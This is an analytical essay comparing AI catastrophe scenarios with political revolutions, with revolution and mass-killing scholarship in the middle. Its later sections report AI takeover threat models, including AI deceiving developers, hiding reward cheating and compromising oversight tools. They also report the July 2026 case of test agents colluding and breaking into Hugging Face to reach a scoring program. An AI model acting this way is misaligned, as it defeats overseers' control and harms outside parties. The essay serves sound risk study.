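# Would an AI Catastrophe Resemble a Political Revolution, and Does It Matter Who Controls the AI?

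## The question and the terms it needs

People fear different kinds of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Some fear that an AI could pursue a goal its builders never wanted, that they would fail to stop it, and that it would kill rich and poor alike. Others fear that a few people could completely control an AI that does whatever they ask, and would then no longer need anyone else's work, votes or consent. The first case looks like an engineering failure, while the second looks more like an old political problem and invites comparison with political revolutions, in which mass mobilisation overthrows a government and new institutions follow.

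Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), warned of two dangers from AI in a post on X on 14 September 2026. According to Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, the first was that humans could lose control of AI, and Altman wanted safety and alignment techniques to stay ahead of what the models can do. The second was concentrated power, where one person or company might use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. The News International's *‘AI could go very wrong’* (2026) adds his examples of a single country or lab ending up with too much power. Altman called the route between the two dangers a "narrow middle path".

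The post came two days after Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had called for slower AI development. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine mal* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the slowdown on the condition that no handful of entities could control its mechanism. A chief executive's post is poor evidence of how likely either outcome is, particularly when he runs one of the labs that could end up with the power he warns about. But it does show that the people building these systems now discuss both dangers together in public.

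Altman returned to the subject on 30 November, when he asked for limits on how smart AI may become relative to humans. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his aim that "people remain in control of the future". This doesn't specify which people, so the condition would be met whether eight billion people had a say or only one company's board did.

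### Superintelligence, alignment and holders

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field, including science, strategy and persuasion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or field mice. Both fears usually assume superintelligence, because that level of capability would make a runaway system so hard to stop and would let its owners do without everyone else. The assumption is probably stronger than either fear needs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that more limited systems can also be difficult to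 control once they are used at sufficient scale or feed into important decisions.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what the people controlling it intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. A misaligned system need not be malicious or conscious. Engineers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the system for the behaviour they want. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. First, the reward is only a proxy for what the engineers want, so a capable system may find a way to collect it without doing the job. Second, even if the system behaves well throughout training, many different goals could have produced that behaviour, so nobody can be sure what it will do in a new setting. A real but limited example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

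Writers also use "alignment" in a second sense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes misaligned systems in one place as pursuing goals that differ from human intentions and in another as pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values. These two standards conflict when the person in charge of the AI has terrible intentions. An AI that faithfully helps a dictator round up his opponents is aligned by the definition above, but misaligned if the standard is human values. So when one person claims that solving alignment would remove the danger and another denies it, they may only be using the word differently.

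Alignment also differs from control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, compares the two in a table. A superintelligence that nobody could overrule might still act in line with human goals. The worst case is a system that is both misaligned and beyond control.

Discussing the fear of a few owners requires two more terms. A holder is the person, company or state whose instructions a powerful AI system is meant to follow. The distribution of control is how many independent holders there are and how evenly capability is spread among them. Counting companies is not enough to measure it. If twenty companies have powerful AI but one is years ahead, the distribution is closer to having one holder than twenty. Ten companies that all take orders from one government are also closer to one holder than to ten.

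### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

Extinction is the death of every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a fictional example in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak summarises in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). An AI called Sable escapes from its developers and creates a virus. Humans, desperate for a cure, give it computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, then pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology, leaving the Earth uninhabitable. This last step matters because a virus alone would very likely leave survivors somewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that because humans live in scattered places, and some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others, a process that wrecks global institutions still needs an additional mechanism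 to kill everyone who remains.

A mass-casualty outcome is an event or policy that kills millions of people or more but leaves survivors. Grey and Segerie give two examples of catastrophes from which humanity can recover: the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, and the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population.

Disempowerment means that people lastingly lose the ability to influence the decisions that govern their lives, whether or not they die. It need not start with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people and institutions might hand one decision after another to automated systems because these seem more capable or cheaper. Each step could be reasonable, but together the steps could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, until people keep their formal authority but have no real influence. Handing over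 decisions is not disempowerment as long as people can still take them back.

Sienicki and Sienicki define this outcome as a loss suffered by humanity as a whole, and represent human agency with a single number between 0 and 1. As they acknowledge, this leaves open how influence is divided among people. Suppose a dozen humans rule the world through obedient AI. Humans still steer civilisation in a sense, but nearly all of them have lost any say in it. Under the definition above, which focuses on people's influence over their own lives, those subjects are clearly disempowered. Grey and Segerie similarly count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, meaning a threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

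People often use arguments about one of these outcomes as if they settled another. Showing that the owners of obedient AI would let millions of poor people starve establishes mass casualties but not extinction, since the owners would still be alive. If someone shows that a misaligned AI would seize power, that establishes disempowerment, but it takes a further argument to show that anyone would die, let alone everyone. Similarly, an argument that humans would not go extinct doesn't show that the survivors would be free or that there would be many of them.

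Sienicki and Sienicki put part of this in a formula. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about. Let $E$ be any of three permanent losses: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or permanent disempowerment. Let $Q$ be the probability of avoiding all three once the catastrophe has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

If, to use invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards is 90%, catastrophe contributes one percentage point to the total. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without such a catastrophe, most obviously through slow disempowerment. Anyone who estimates only the risk of catastrophe is in effect setting that term to zero, which needs a separate argument.

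### Four cases

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we ask, for each imagined future, whether the AI obeys its holder and whether there are few holders or many.

| | Few holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI obeys** | The holders dominate everyone else | Some holder uses AI for mass destruction, or holders fight each other |
| **The AI does not obey** | One project loses control and its AI takes over, from the holders too | Systems escape control in several places and nobody can stop them all |

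When only a few people or groups control obedient AI, the typical danger is domination. In the past, a ruler who wanted to persecute opponents needed officials and soldiers, some of whom might refuse. Barak imagines a data centre full of AI tax agents that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government ordered them to target its political opponents. Another example is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need.

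Spreading control of obedient AI among many holders also spreads the power to destroy. If thousands of people have systems that could help design a pathogen, it takes only one of them to try. Rival states could also go to war even if their AI systems obeyed them and nothing malfunctioned.

If the AI does not obey and there are few holders, the danger is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against the wishes of the people who are supposed to control them. This could begin inside a single project, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario Barak discusses. In it, each generation of AI helps to build and align the next, until a badly misaligned one deceives its developers and makes its successor even more misaligned. The holders in such a scenario lose their power along with everyone else, even though they own the system.

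If there are many holders and the systems are disobedient, control could fail in more places, and no single switch would turn everything off. Rendall and colleagues note that an AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones, and that AIs that don't prioritize accumulating power are likely to lose influence to those that do.

Amodei's list of dangers fits this scheme fairly well. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks what a national security adviser should fear if a new country appeared with 50 million people (his figure, as quoted by Gizmodo), all far more capable than anyone alive today. He separates the risk that this country has hostile goals of its own from the risks that remain if it simply follows instructions. Terrorists might then use it to cause destruction, or a dictator might use it to seize power.

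Real situations will be messier than the table, partly because obedience comes in degrees. Barak thinks that current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or misread it but mostly do not secretly pursue some unrelated goal. He concedes that this could change as capabilities grow. If things did go wrong, his best guess is a "hot mess", a combination of smaller failures with no single cause, which would span all four cases.

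He also points out that a policy meant to prevent one case can make another more likely. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may keep them away from terrorists, but it also reduces the number of holders. Wide access increases the number of holders but may let terrorists get the models.

### Cause, victims and remedy

People also fail to distinguish between who causes a danger, who would suffer from it, and who can remove it. Researchers mostly classify AI risks by cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several of these schemes, including one that divides the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Grey and Segerie say they divide risks by cause to find out where intervention would work best. This is a sensible first step, but knowing the cause of a danger does not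 establish who would suffer from it or who can remove it.

The race between the United States and China is a good illustration. Rendall and colleagues argue that if a government believes the first country to reach AGI could dominate the world, it has a reason to hurry, and hurrying puts pressure on safety practices and regulation. Weaker safety then raises the chance that a superintelligence escapes human control, which could endanger everyone, including the citizens and leaders of the country that won. The cause here is political and the victims are universal. The remedy is partly technical, because engineers would have to find better ways to align these systems, and partly political, because governments would have to give them the time to do it. (Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could help to bring one about.)

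The race to build AI is a political cause of catastrophe, but it would lead to loss of control only if alignment is hard. If alignment turned out to be easy, even hurried developers would produce obedient systems, and the worry would shift to what the winner did with them. The risk of war between the racers would remain whether alignment was easy or hard.

Other combinations are possible. If the danger lies entirely in an unsolved engineering problem, a government could still remove it by forbidding anyone to build the system, which is a political remedy for a technical cause. Barak proposes to guard against a government abusing its power by giving courts, legislators and journalists strong AI systems of their own, so that they can monitor what the government does with its AI. That remedy relies on technology, though the threat comes from people.

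Two common inferences fail for this reason. Even if a misaligned superintelligence would kill rich and poor alike, it doesn't follow that class and profit have nothing to do with the danger, because a danger to everyone may still arise from the choices of a few. And even if companies chasing profit create the danger, taking AI away from them would not necessarily end it, since the new holder might not know how to make the system obey.

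## What a political revolution is and how it kills

Revolutions have led to millions of deaths, but usually few people die when power changes hands. Most of the deaths come later, from civil war, famine or the new government's campaigns against its enemies. Some revolutions kill hardly anyone. A comparison with AI therefore depends on the revolution and the stage of it being compared.

### Revolution, coup, civil war and conquest

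Scholars disagree about what a political revolution requires beyond mass mobilisation and new institutions. In *France, Russia, China*, the sociologist Theda Skocpol defined a social revolution narrowly, as a rapid, basic transformation of socio-economic and political institutions, carried out partly through class upheavals from below. By her account, only a handful of successful revolutions qualify.

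Another sociologist, Charles Tilly, defined a revolution as a forcible transfer of state power in which at least two blocs make incompatible claims to rule, and a significant part of the population accepts each claim. This definition covers far more cases, including many civil wars.

Skocpol's generation of theorists explained revolutions by the structural weaknesses of regimes. Goldstone (2001), in *Toward a fourth generation of revolutionary theory*, describes how critics wanted to add leadership, ideology and how people come to identify with a movement. The corresponding definition requires an attempt to transform political institutions, mass mobilisation and action outside the normal channels, but it doesn't require a class revolt. Maisano, in *What Does Revolution Mean in the 21st Century*, quotes a similar definition from the political scientist Mark Beissinger: "a mass siege of an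 incumbent regime by its own population", aimed at regime change and substantive political or social change.

In a coup, a small group seizes the state, usually from inside it, without mass mobilisation. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, notes that coup leaders tend to be officers or other insiders who avoid long fights, because a split in the army could lead to civil war. Many coups are therefore short and bloodless. A civil war is sustained fighting between organised armed groups within one country. It can come before or after a revolution, or have nothing to do with one. In a conquest, a foreign army overthrows the government.

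These categories overlap in practice. Kim uses a list of 76 revolutions compiled by the political scientist Jeff Colgan, and 36 of them happened during internal armed conflict. Colgan counts a change of ruler as a revolution if it happened by force or through mass demonstrations and the new government then made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, official ideology, or the relationship between state and religion. He doesn't require violence, so the peaceful overthrow of communist regimes in Eastern Europe can count.

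The French upheaval of 1789 was a revolution by any of these definitions, and so was the Russian one of February 1917, when strikes and protests in Petrograd, the capital, spread to the soldiers and brought down the tsar. October 1917 is harder to classify. The Bolsheviks, a disciplined socialist party, used armed workers, soldiers and sailors to take the capital from a weak provisional government. It looks like a coup because relatively few people took part, but the party had wide support among urban workers and soldiers, and it then transformed property, government and the official ideology. It seems most accurate to call October a coup within a revolution, because a small group took over an upheaval that a much larger group had started.

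Iran's 1979 revolution easily meets the broader definitions, since huge crowds marched, oil workers went on strike and an Islamic republic replaced the monarchy. It is harder to fit to Skocpol's definition, which includes a class revolt from below, because the uprising was mostly urban and religious.

### From crisis to consolidation

According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Skocpol's book on France, Russia and China argues that each country's revolution started when its autocratic monarchy collapsed under foreign pressure. In France the pressure came largely through debts from past wars, and in Russia through the First World War. Iran fits less well, since the Shah had lost no war and still had large oil revenues.

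A crisis is much more dangerous to a ruler when the elites are divided. French judges and nobles resisted new taxes, which pushed Louis XVI to summon the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. In Russia, the tsar's generals urged him to abdicate. Most of these people wanted concessions or a different ruler, not a revolution, but their quarrel with the government gave everyone else a chance to challenge it.

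Mass mobilisation is harder to explain, because a person who protests alone is likely to go to prison and achieve nothing. Granovetter (1978) modelled this problem by giving each person a threshold, the proportion of the group they would have to see join a riot before joining it themselves. Radicals have low thresholds, since they gain more from rioting or fear arrest less. "Instigators" have a threshold of zero and will riot even if nobody else does.

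Suppose a square contains 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 starts rioting. The person at 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, so the person at 2 joins. This continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person at 0 would still start, but nobody would be willing to join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one participant.

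To put this more formally, let $F(x)$ be the number of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower. If $x_t$ people are rioting at one step, the number at the next step is

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$$

and the crowd stops growing when $F(x) = x$. In the first square, $F(0)=1$, $F(1)=2$, $F(2)=3$, and the two sides don't meet until $x = 100$. In the second square, $F(1) = 1$, so growth stops immediately. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer would probably conclude that the first crowd was furious and the second content, although they are almost identical.

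Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in what individuals do makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps, and so more predictable. In the second square, one person joining on impulse would bring the number of rioters to two, and the rest would then join in turn.

The economist Timur Kuran added an explanation of why nobody can see a revolution coming. People who dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak, which he calls preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that a government that appears unshakeable might therefore lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, since each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next. Afterwards the revolution looks inevitable, because it has exposed conflicts that people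 had kept hidden.

Kuran gave some examples in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion. Several weeks before the February Revolution, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution, and the Iranian revolution was also unexpected. The theory explains these surprises well, but it's difficult to test. If nobody can observe private preferences beforehand, we can't use it to predict which regime is about to fall, and almost any sudden collapse will seem to fit it afterward.

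A large crowd is still not enough. Even weak and corrupt states usually have far more resources than their opponents, as Kim points out, so a great deal depends on whether soldiers and police obey. In July 1789 many of the French Guards, a royal regiment stationed in Paris, sided with the crowd that took the Bastille fortress. In February 1917 the Petrograd garrison mutinied after some of its units had fired on demonstrators. The Iranian army declared itself neutral in February 1979, and the Shah's last government fell the same day. Kim lists Serbia in 2000, Ukraine in 2004, and Egypt and Tunisia in 2011 as more recent cases where disobedience within the security forces weakened a regime. The threshold model also helps explain mutinies, because a soldier who refuses an order alone may face execution, but a government can't easily shoot a whole regiment that refuses together.

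Once the old ruler has gone, the winners often turn on each other. People who agree that a king must go may still disagree about property, religion or who should govern next. In France, the Jacobins purged their rivals in 1793, and their leader Robespierre was guillotined a year later. The Bolsheviks fought monarchists, liberals and other socialists. In Iran, Ayatollah Khomeini's government turned on the Mujahedin, a movement that had also opposed the Shah.

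Finally, one faction consolidates its power. It purges the old army or builds a new one, and Kim argues that the resulting army is often unusually disciplined and loyal. His examples include the communist armies of China, Vietnam and Cuba, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The disobedience among soldiers that made the revolution possible is therefore less likely to protect people from the new government.

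### How many people died, and when

Revolutionaries can seize power with little loss of life. About a hundred people died in the attack on the Bastille, and the Bolsheviks took Petrograd in October with very few deaths. The Iranian uprising was bloodier, though later counts put its toll in the low thousands, far below the 60,000 the new government claimed.

A government already in office did most of the killing in the French Terror of 1793 and 1794. The historian Donald Greer counted nearly 17,000 death sentences and estimated 35,000 to 40,000 deaths in total, including people who died in jail or were executed without trial. The war in the Vendée, a region of western France that rebelled against the new republic, killed several times as many. Common estimates are 150,000 to 250,000 deaths on both sides combined, including many civilians whom republican troops massacred. The two totals overlap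 because courts in rebel areas passed many of the death sentences Greer counted.

The Russian Civil War was an order of magnitude deadlier than either. Historians estimate about 7 million to 12 million deaths, depending partly on how much of the 1921–22 famine they include. Most of the victims were civilians who died of disease and hunger. Both sides also carried out massacres, and estimates of executions by the Bolshevik political police range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. It is hard to say how many of these deaths the revolution caused. Russia was losing a world war and running short of food before the tsar fell, but the civil war and the seizure of grain made the hunger much worse.

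In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, took the capital in April 1975 after a civil war. Most of the deaths came after its victory. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, the political scientist Barbara Harff (2003) estimates 1.9 million to 3.5 million victims between then and January 1979, in a country of roughly 8 million people. She warns that some of the figures in her list of mass killings are "little more than guesses", and many other estimates for Cambodia are lower, at around 1.5 million to 2 million. Famine and state killing are also difficult to separate, because many people died of starvation or overwork under the government's policies.

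| Episode | Estimated deaths | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| French Terror, 1793–94 | 35,000–40,000 | Execution, prison conditions |
| War in the Vendée, from 1793 | About 150,000–250,000 | Civil war, massacres |
| Russian Civil War and its aftermath, 1917–22 | About 7–12 million | Disease and famine, then fighting and executions |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.9–3.5 million (Harff); often 1.5–2 million elsewhere | Execution, starvation, forced labour |

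### Do revolutions cause mass killing?

Looking only at the bloodiest revolutions makes the link between revolution and genocide seem closer than it is. In *The Armenian Genocide and the Holocaust in Comparative Perspective*, Melson (2002) finds that both genocides followed the same pattern: an old regime fell, a movement with an ideology of transforming society took power, and the genocide followed during a world war. He argues that revolution and war provided the opportunity, while ideology provided the motive. War closed off societies and encouraged military solutions to social problems, so revolutionaries who wanted a new national identity could try to eliminate the groups that did not fit it.

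In *Genocide in Cambodia and Ethiopia*, Kissi (2012) reports Melson's broader claim that revolutionary states were the chief perpetrators of genocide in the twentieth century. But Melson's two main cases both ended in genocide, so comparing them cannot show how often revolutions end that way. In *An Interview with Robert Melson* (Mouradian, 2005), Melson acknowledges that the English and American revolutions did not lead to genocide, and that imperialism rather than revolution destroyed Native American and African peoples. He also uses the word "revolution" loosely there, describing the Young Turks' 1908 takeover of the Ottoman Empire as a coup and Hitler's rise as "a kind of a revolution".

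Harff's study handles the selection problem better because it includes upheavals that did not end in mass murder. She examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or politicide (the mass killing of people for their political opposition). She then looked at conditions a year before the killing began and found six that raised the risk: greater past upheaval, an earlier genocide, autocracy, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, little foreign trade, and an exclusionary ideology (one that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people). For a country already in crisis, the probability of genocide or politicide was about 3% with none of these conditions and 90% with all six.

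In her data, upheaval was nearly necessary for genocide or politicide but far from sufficient. All but one of the 37 episodes on her full list occurred during or just after an upheaval, but more than 90 state failures did not lead to genocide or politicide within four years. Her model correctly identified 26 of the 35 genocides and politicides but raised false alarms for 25 of the 91 other crises. She tested it on the same data she had used to build it, and Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, found that without adjustments the model gives no usable forecast of later cases.

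Harff's definition of mass killing also covers events much smaller than a catastrophe that kills millions. She counts the murder of about 900 Iranian Baha'is, a religious minority, as genocide. Only four episodes on her list have a lowest estimate of at least a million victims.

Other researchers disagree about how much upheaval matters. *Why Genocide Occurs* (2016) looks for combinations of conditions sufficient for genocide in 139 cases. Autocracy and the political salience of an elite's ethnicity were sufficient when combined with either upheaval or an exclusionary ideology, so upheaval was not required. Matthew Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) reports that civil war was the most consistent predictor of mass killing, and that openings in the political order predicted it better than the concentration of power did. This is evidence against the idea that more concentrated power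 always means more killing.

Kim distinguished revolutions from coups in a study of individual leaders in 162 countries between 1955 and 2004. Revolutionary leaders held office in only 13% of the country-years but started 18 of the 41 mass killings. With statistical controls, their chance of starting one was about 1.3% a year, compared with 0.3% for other leaders. At a constant rate, that would be about 12% over ten years in power, compared with 3%. Kim found no significant increase in risk for leaders who had taken power irregularly without a revolution, such as by a coup.

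Kim also found that the danger was still elevated after revolutionary leaders had spent ten to twenty-five years in power, so post-revolutionary chaos can't be the whole explanation. Unlike Melson, he found no evidence that the effect depended on war. The extra risk was concentrated among leaders with an exclusionary ideology. He suggests that revolutions also select people who tolerate risk and have already used violence successfully, though he can't tell how much each trait contributes.

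*Final solutions* (Valentino, 2004) puts even more weight on leaders and less on ethnic hatred or undemocratic government. Valentino defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. He compared twentieth-century cases, including the communist killings in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia, ethnic genocides, and campaigns against guerrillas. In his view, small groups of leaders usually start mass killing as a strategy to achieve their main goals or remove threats.

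Those threats may come from inside the ruling group. In *Genocidal Consolidation*, van der Maat points out that in roughly 40% of episodes of mass violence, including Cambodia's, the victims lived in territory the regime already held securely. Killing them could not have deprived guerrillas of support, and he links such violence to rivalry within the elite. If he is right, a struggle among a revolution's winners can lead to the deaths of people who have no part in it.

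### Soldiers, subjects and survivors

Even the most murderous revolutionary governments needed other people to identify the victims, guard them, transport them and shoot them, often for months and across a whole country. Any of these people could have refused, warned the victims or deserted. Mass killings happened because many of them complied, but Kim treats refusal as one of the risks that leaders must weigh before they give the order.

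The winners also needed a living population, because mass killing destroys skills and infrastructure, creates refugees and reduces the state's revenue. The Khmer Rouge emptied the cities but put the people it drove out to work growing rice. This need protected populations as a whole much better than it protected any particular group within them, since a government could murder a minority and still tax everyone else. It also gave people some leverage, because rulers who took too much from them risked another revolt.

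Finally, the losers could come back, or someone else could remove the winners. In Kim's data, about 40% of revolutionary leaders lost power within five years, compared with about 70% of other leaders. The French monarchy returned in 1814. In January 1979 the Vietnamese army, fighting alongside Cambodians who had fled the Khmer Rouge, drove Pol Pot from the capital. Sometimes the reversal took much longer. The Soviet state that grew out of October 1917 lasted until 1991, by which time most of the people who had lived through its founding had died.

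## Whether an AI takeover would resemble a revolution

The idea that artificial workers might overthrow their makers is older than the electronic computer. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people that a company sells as cheap workers. Governments also buy them as soldiers and use them against rioting human workers. After a scientist makes some of them more like humans, the robots organise, issue a manifesto declaring humanity their enemy, and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder. They spare him because he works with his hands, as they do.

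A historian of revolutions would recognize most of the robots' uprising, including an exploited class, a manifesto, and soldiers who turn on the people who armed them. The ending is less familiar, because the robots win completely and then discover that they needed the humans they defeated. The robots wear out after about twenty years and can't reproduce, the only instructions for making more have been burned, and the robots have killed the engineers who might have worked out the process again.

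### Christiano's forecast

The most prominent recent warning of an AI takeover came from Paul Christiano, who gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gave the lectures in a personal capacity. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and that even the US president could not stop them. This definition would also seem to cover a takeover without a seizure of power, in which people gave AI systems authority step by step and then couldn't take it back.

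Christiano said any number for the risk would be a subjective opinion, because there was no quantitative model to use and no reference class (a set of similar past events). He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He didn't expect them to go that fast, so he hoped the real figure was much lower, but he still called the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports the coin-flip estimate without the condition about speed, which makes him sound more pessimistic than he was.

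His other estimates are lower. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, summarises a later podcast in which Christiano called the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. It is hard to tell how much he changed his mind, because he may have been describing slightly different events.

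Christiano gives separate reasons why AI systems might try to take power and why they might succeed. They might try because training rewards high scores, including those a system gets by cheating unnoticed. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches a system to hide it better. A system that expects a penalty if it is caught has a reason to keep people from finding out, and a much more capable one might treat human oversight in general as an obstacle. El Diario de Sonora quotes him as saying that such systems would prefer people to be distracted, or the tools people rely on to be compromised.

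In his view, AI systems might succeed because they could soon be far more capable than people. Infobae reports one of his examples, a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. A year earlier, AI systems had completed fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably, but by November they completed around 40%. He also said AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had. If AI research went the same way, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thought there could be billions of systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything. He expected them to have advantages in hacking, manipulation, weapons development and controlling robots. A takeover might begin with AI systems gaining control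 of one company, then spreading to others and recruiting human allies, until nobody could remove them. In a podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow.

Zvi takes the forecast seriously but thinks many people will doubt that a local loss of control could snowball in this way. A system pursuing a high score might stop once it has secured one, or because going further seems too risky. People might also notice the problem in time to fix it. Any of these could end the sequence, though they don't rule out a takeover. Christiano's evidence is also much stronger for rapid progress on benchmarks than for the ability to defeat a state, which no AI system has tried to do.

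### Comparing the features

If AI systems did take over, the event would resemble the revolutions of 1789, 1917 and 1979 in some ways but not in others.

| Feature | In past revolutions | In an AI takeover | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | People resent how their rulers treat them | A system could seek power to protect a goal, without resenting anyone | Probably fails |
| Collective action | People join once enough others have joined | Many copies could coordinate quickly, with little fear of punishment | Holds in part |
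| Defection by the regime's forces | Soldiers refuse orders or change sides | Depends on how far those forces rely on AI | Unknown |
| Legitimacy | The winners claim to act for the people | The winners could rule covertly or through human figureheads | Mostly fails |
| Winners' need for the losers | New rulers need workers and taxpayers | AI systems need people until machines can replace them | Holds at first, then may fail |
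| Reversibility | Rivals, foreign armies or later revolts can remove the winners | People might reverse a partial takeover but probably not a complete one | Fails if the takeover is complete |

The most obvious difference is that revolutionaries act out of grievance. A system of the kind Christiano describes would act to protect its score, or whatever else it was pursuing, and would treat people as a threat to that. Its behavior would be closer to the calculation that Valentino attributes to leaders who order mass killings than to the anger of a revolutionary crowd.

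But AI systems can produce political complaints. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) names the researchers as Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen. In each of 3,680 sessions, they told an AI agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. In half the sessions a manager quickly accepted the work. In the rest the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and whether the agent was told that poor performers might be shut down and replaced. Afterwards each agent answered political survey questions on a scale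 from 1 to 7.

Repetitive work made the agents more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. The shift was small, at 2% to 5% of the scale, although Claude's was 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large by convention. The largest effect was on agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude also expressed more support for redistribution and trade unions, but the other two models did not. Surprisingly, neither unequal pay nor rude treatment made much difference.

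The researchers then asked some agents to write a note for a future instance of themselves. New agents that read notes from the repetitive condition expressed more of the same attitudes, even though their own work was easy. An AI agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last, so without such notes a complaint would not carry over.

This falls far short of showing a revolutionary motive. The Free Systems researchers accept that the agents may be playing the role of an overworked employee, a character who appears often in their training data, and some of the output showed that agents knew they were being tested. The experiment measured what agents wrote, and the researchers left it to later work to study whether such agents would shirk or sabotage anything. Each agent also answered alone, so it could not conspire with others.

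### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents with no apparent political or economic complaint jointly attacked a company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests, and meant each to work in isolation. An estimated 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into by the method the test required. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store.

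Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

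The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it tagged 97 as interested in the scoring program or its source code. Twenty-one also mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected an automated judge to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had no such judge, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers.

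Once an agent had shown that part of the attack worked, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents active on the message board. This looks a lot like the cascades in Granovetter's model of riots. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but "task impossible, peers doing it". But a simpler explanation is that news of a successful method gave all the agents at once a reason to join, whether or not they cared how many others had.

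The model also suggests why a population of near-identical agents might be less predictable than a human crowd. Suppose all $N$ agents have the same threshold $k$. Then

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < k \\ N & \text{if } x \ge k \end{cases}$$

The agents do nothing until $k$ of them act for some other reason, and at the next step all the others join. Real agents differ more than this because they have different tasks and have read different things, but about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single model.

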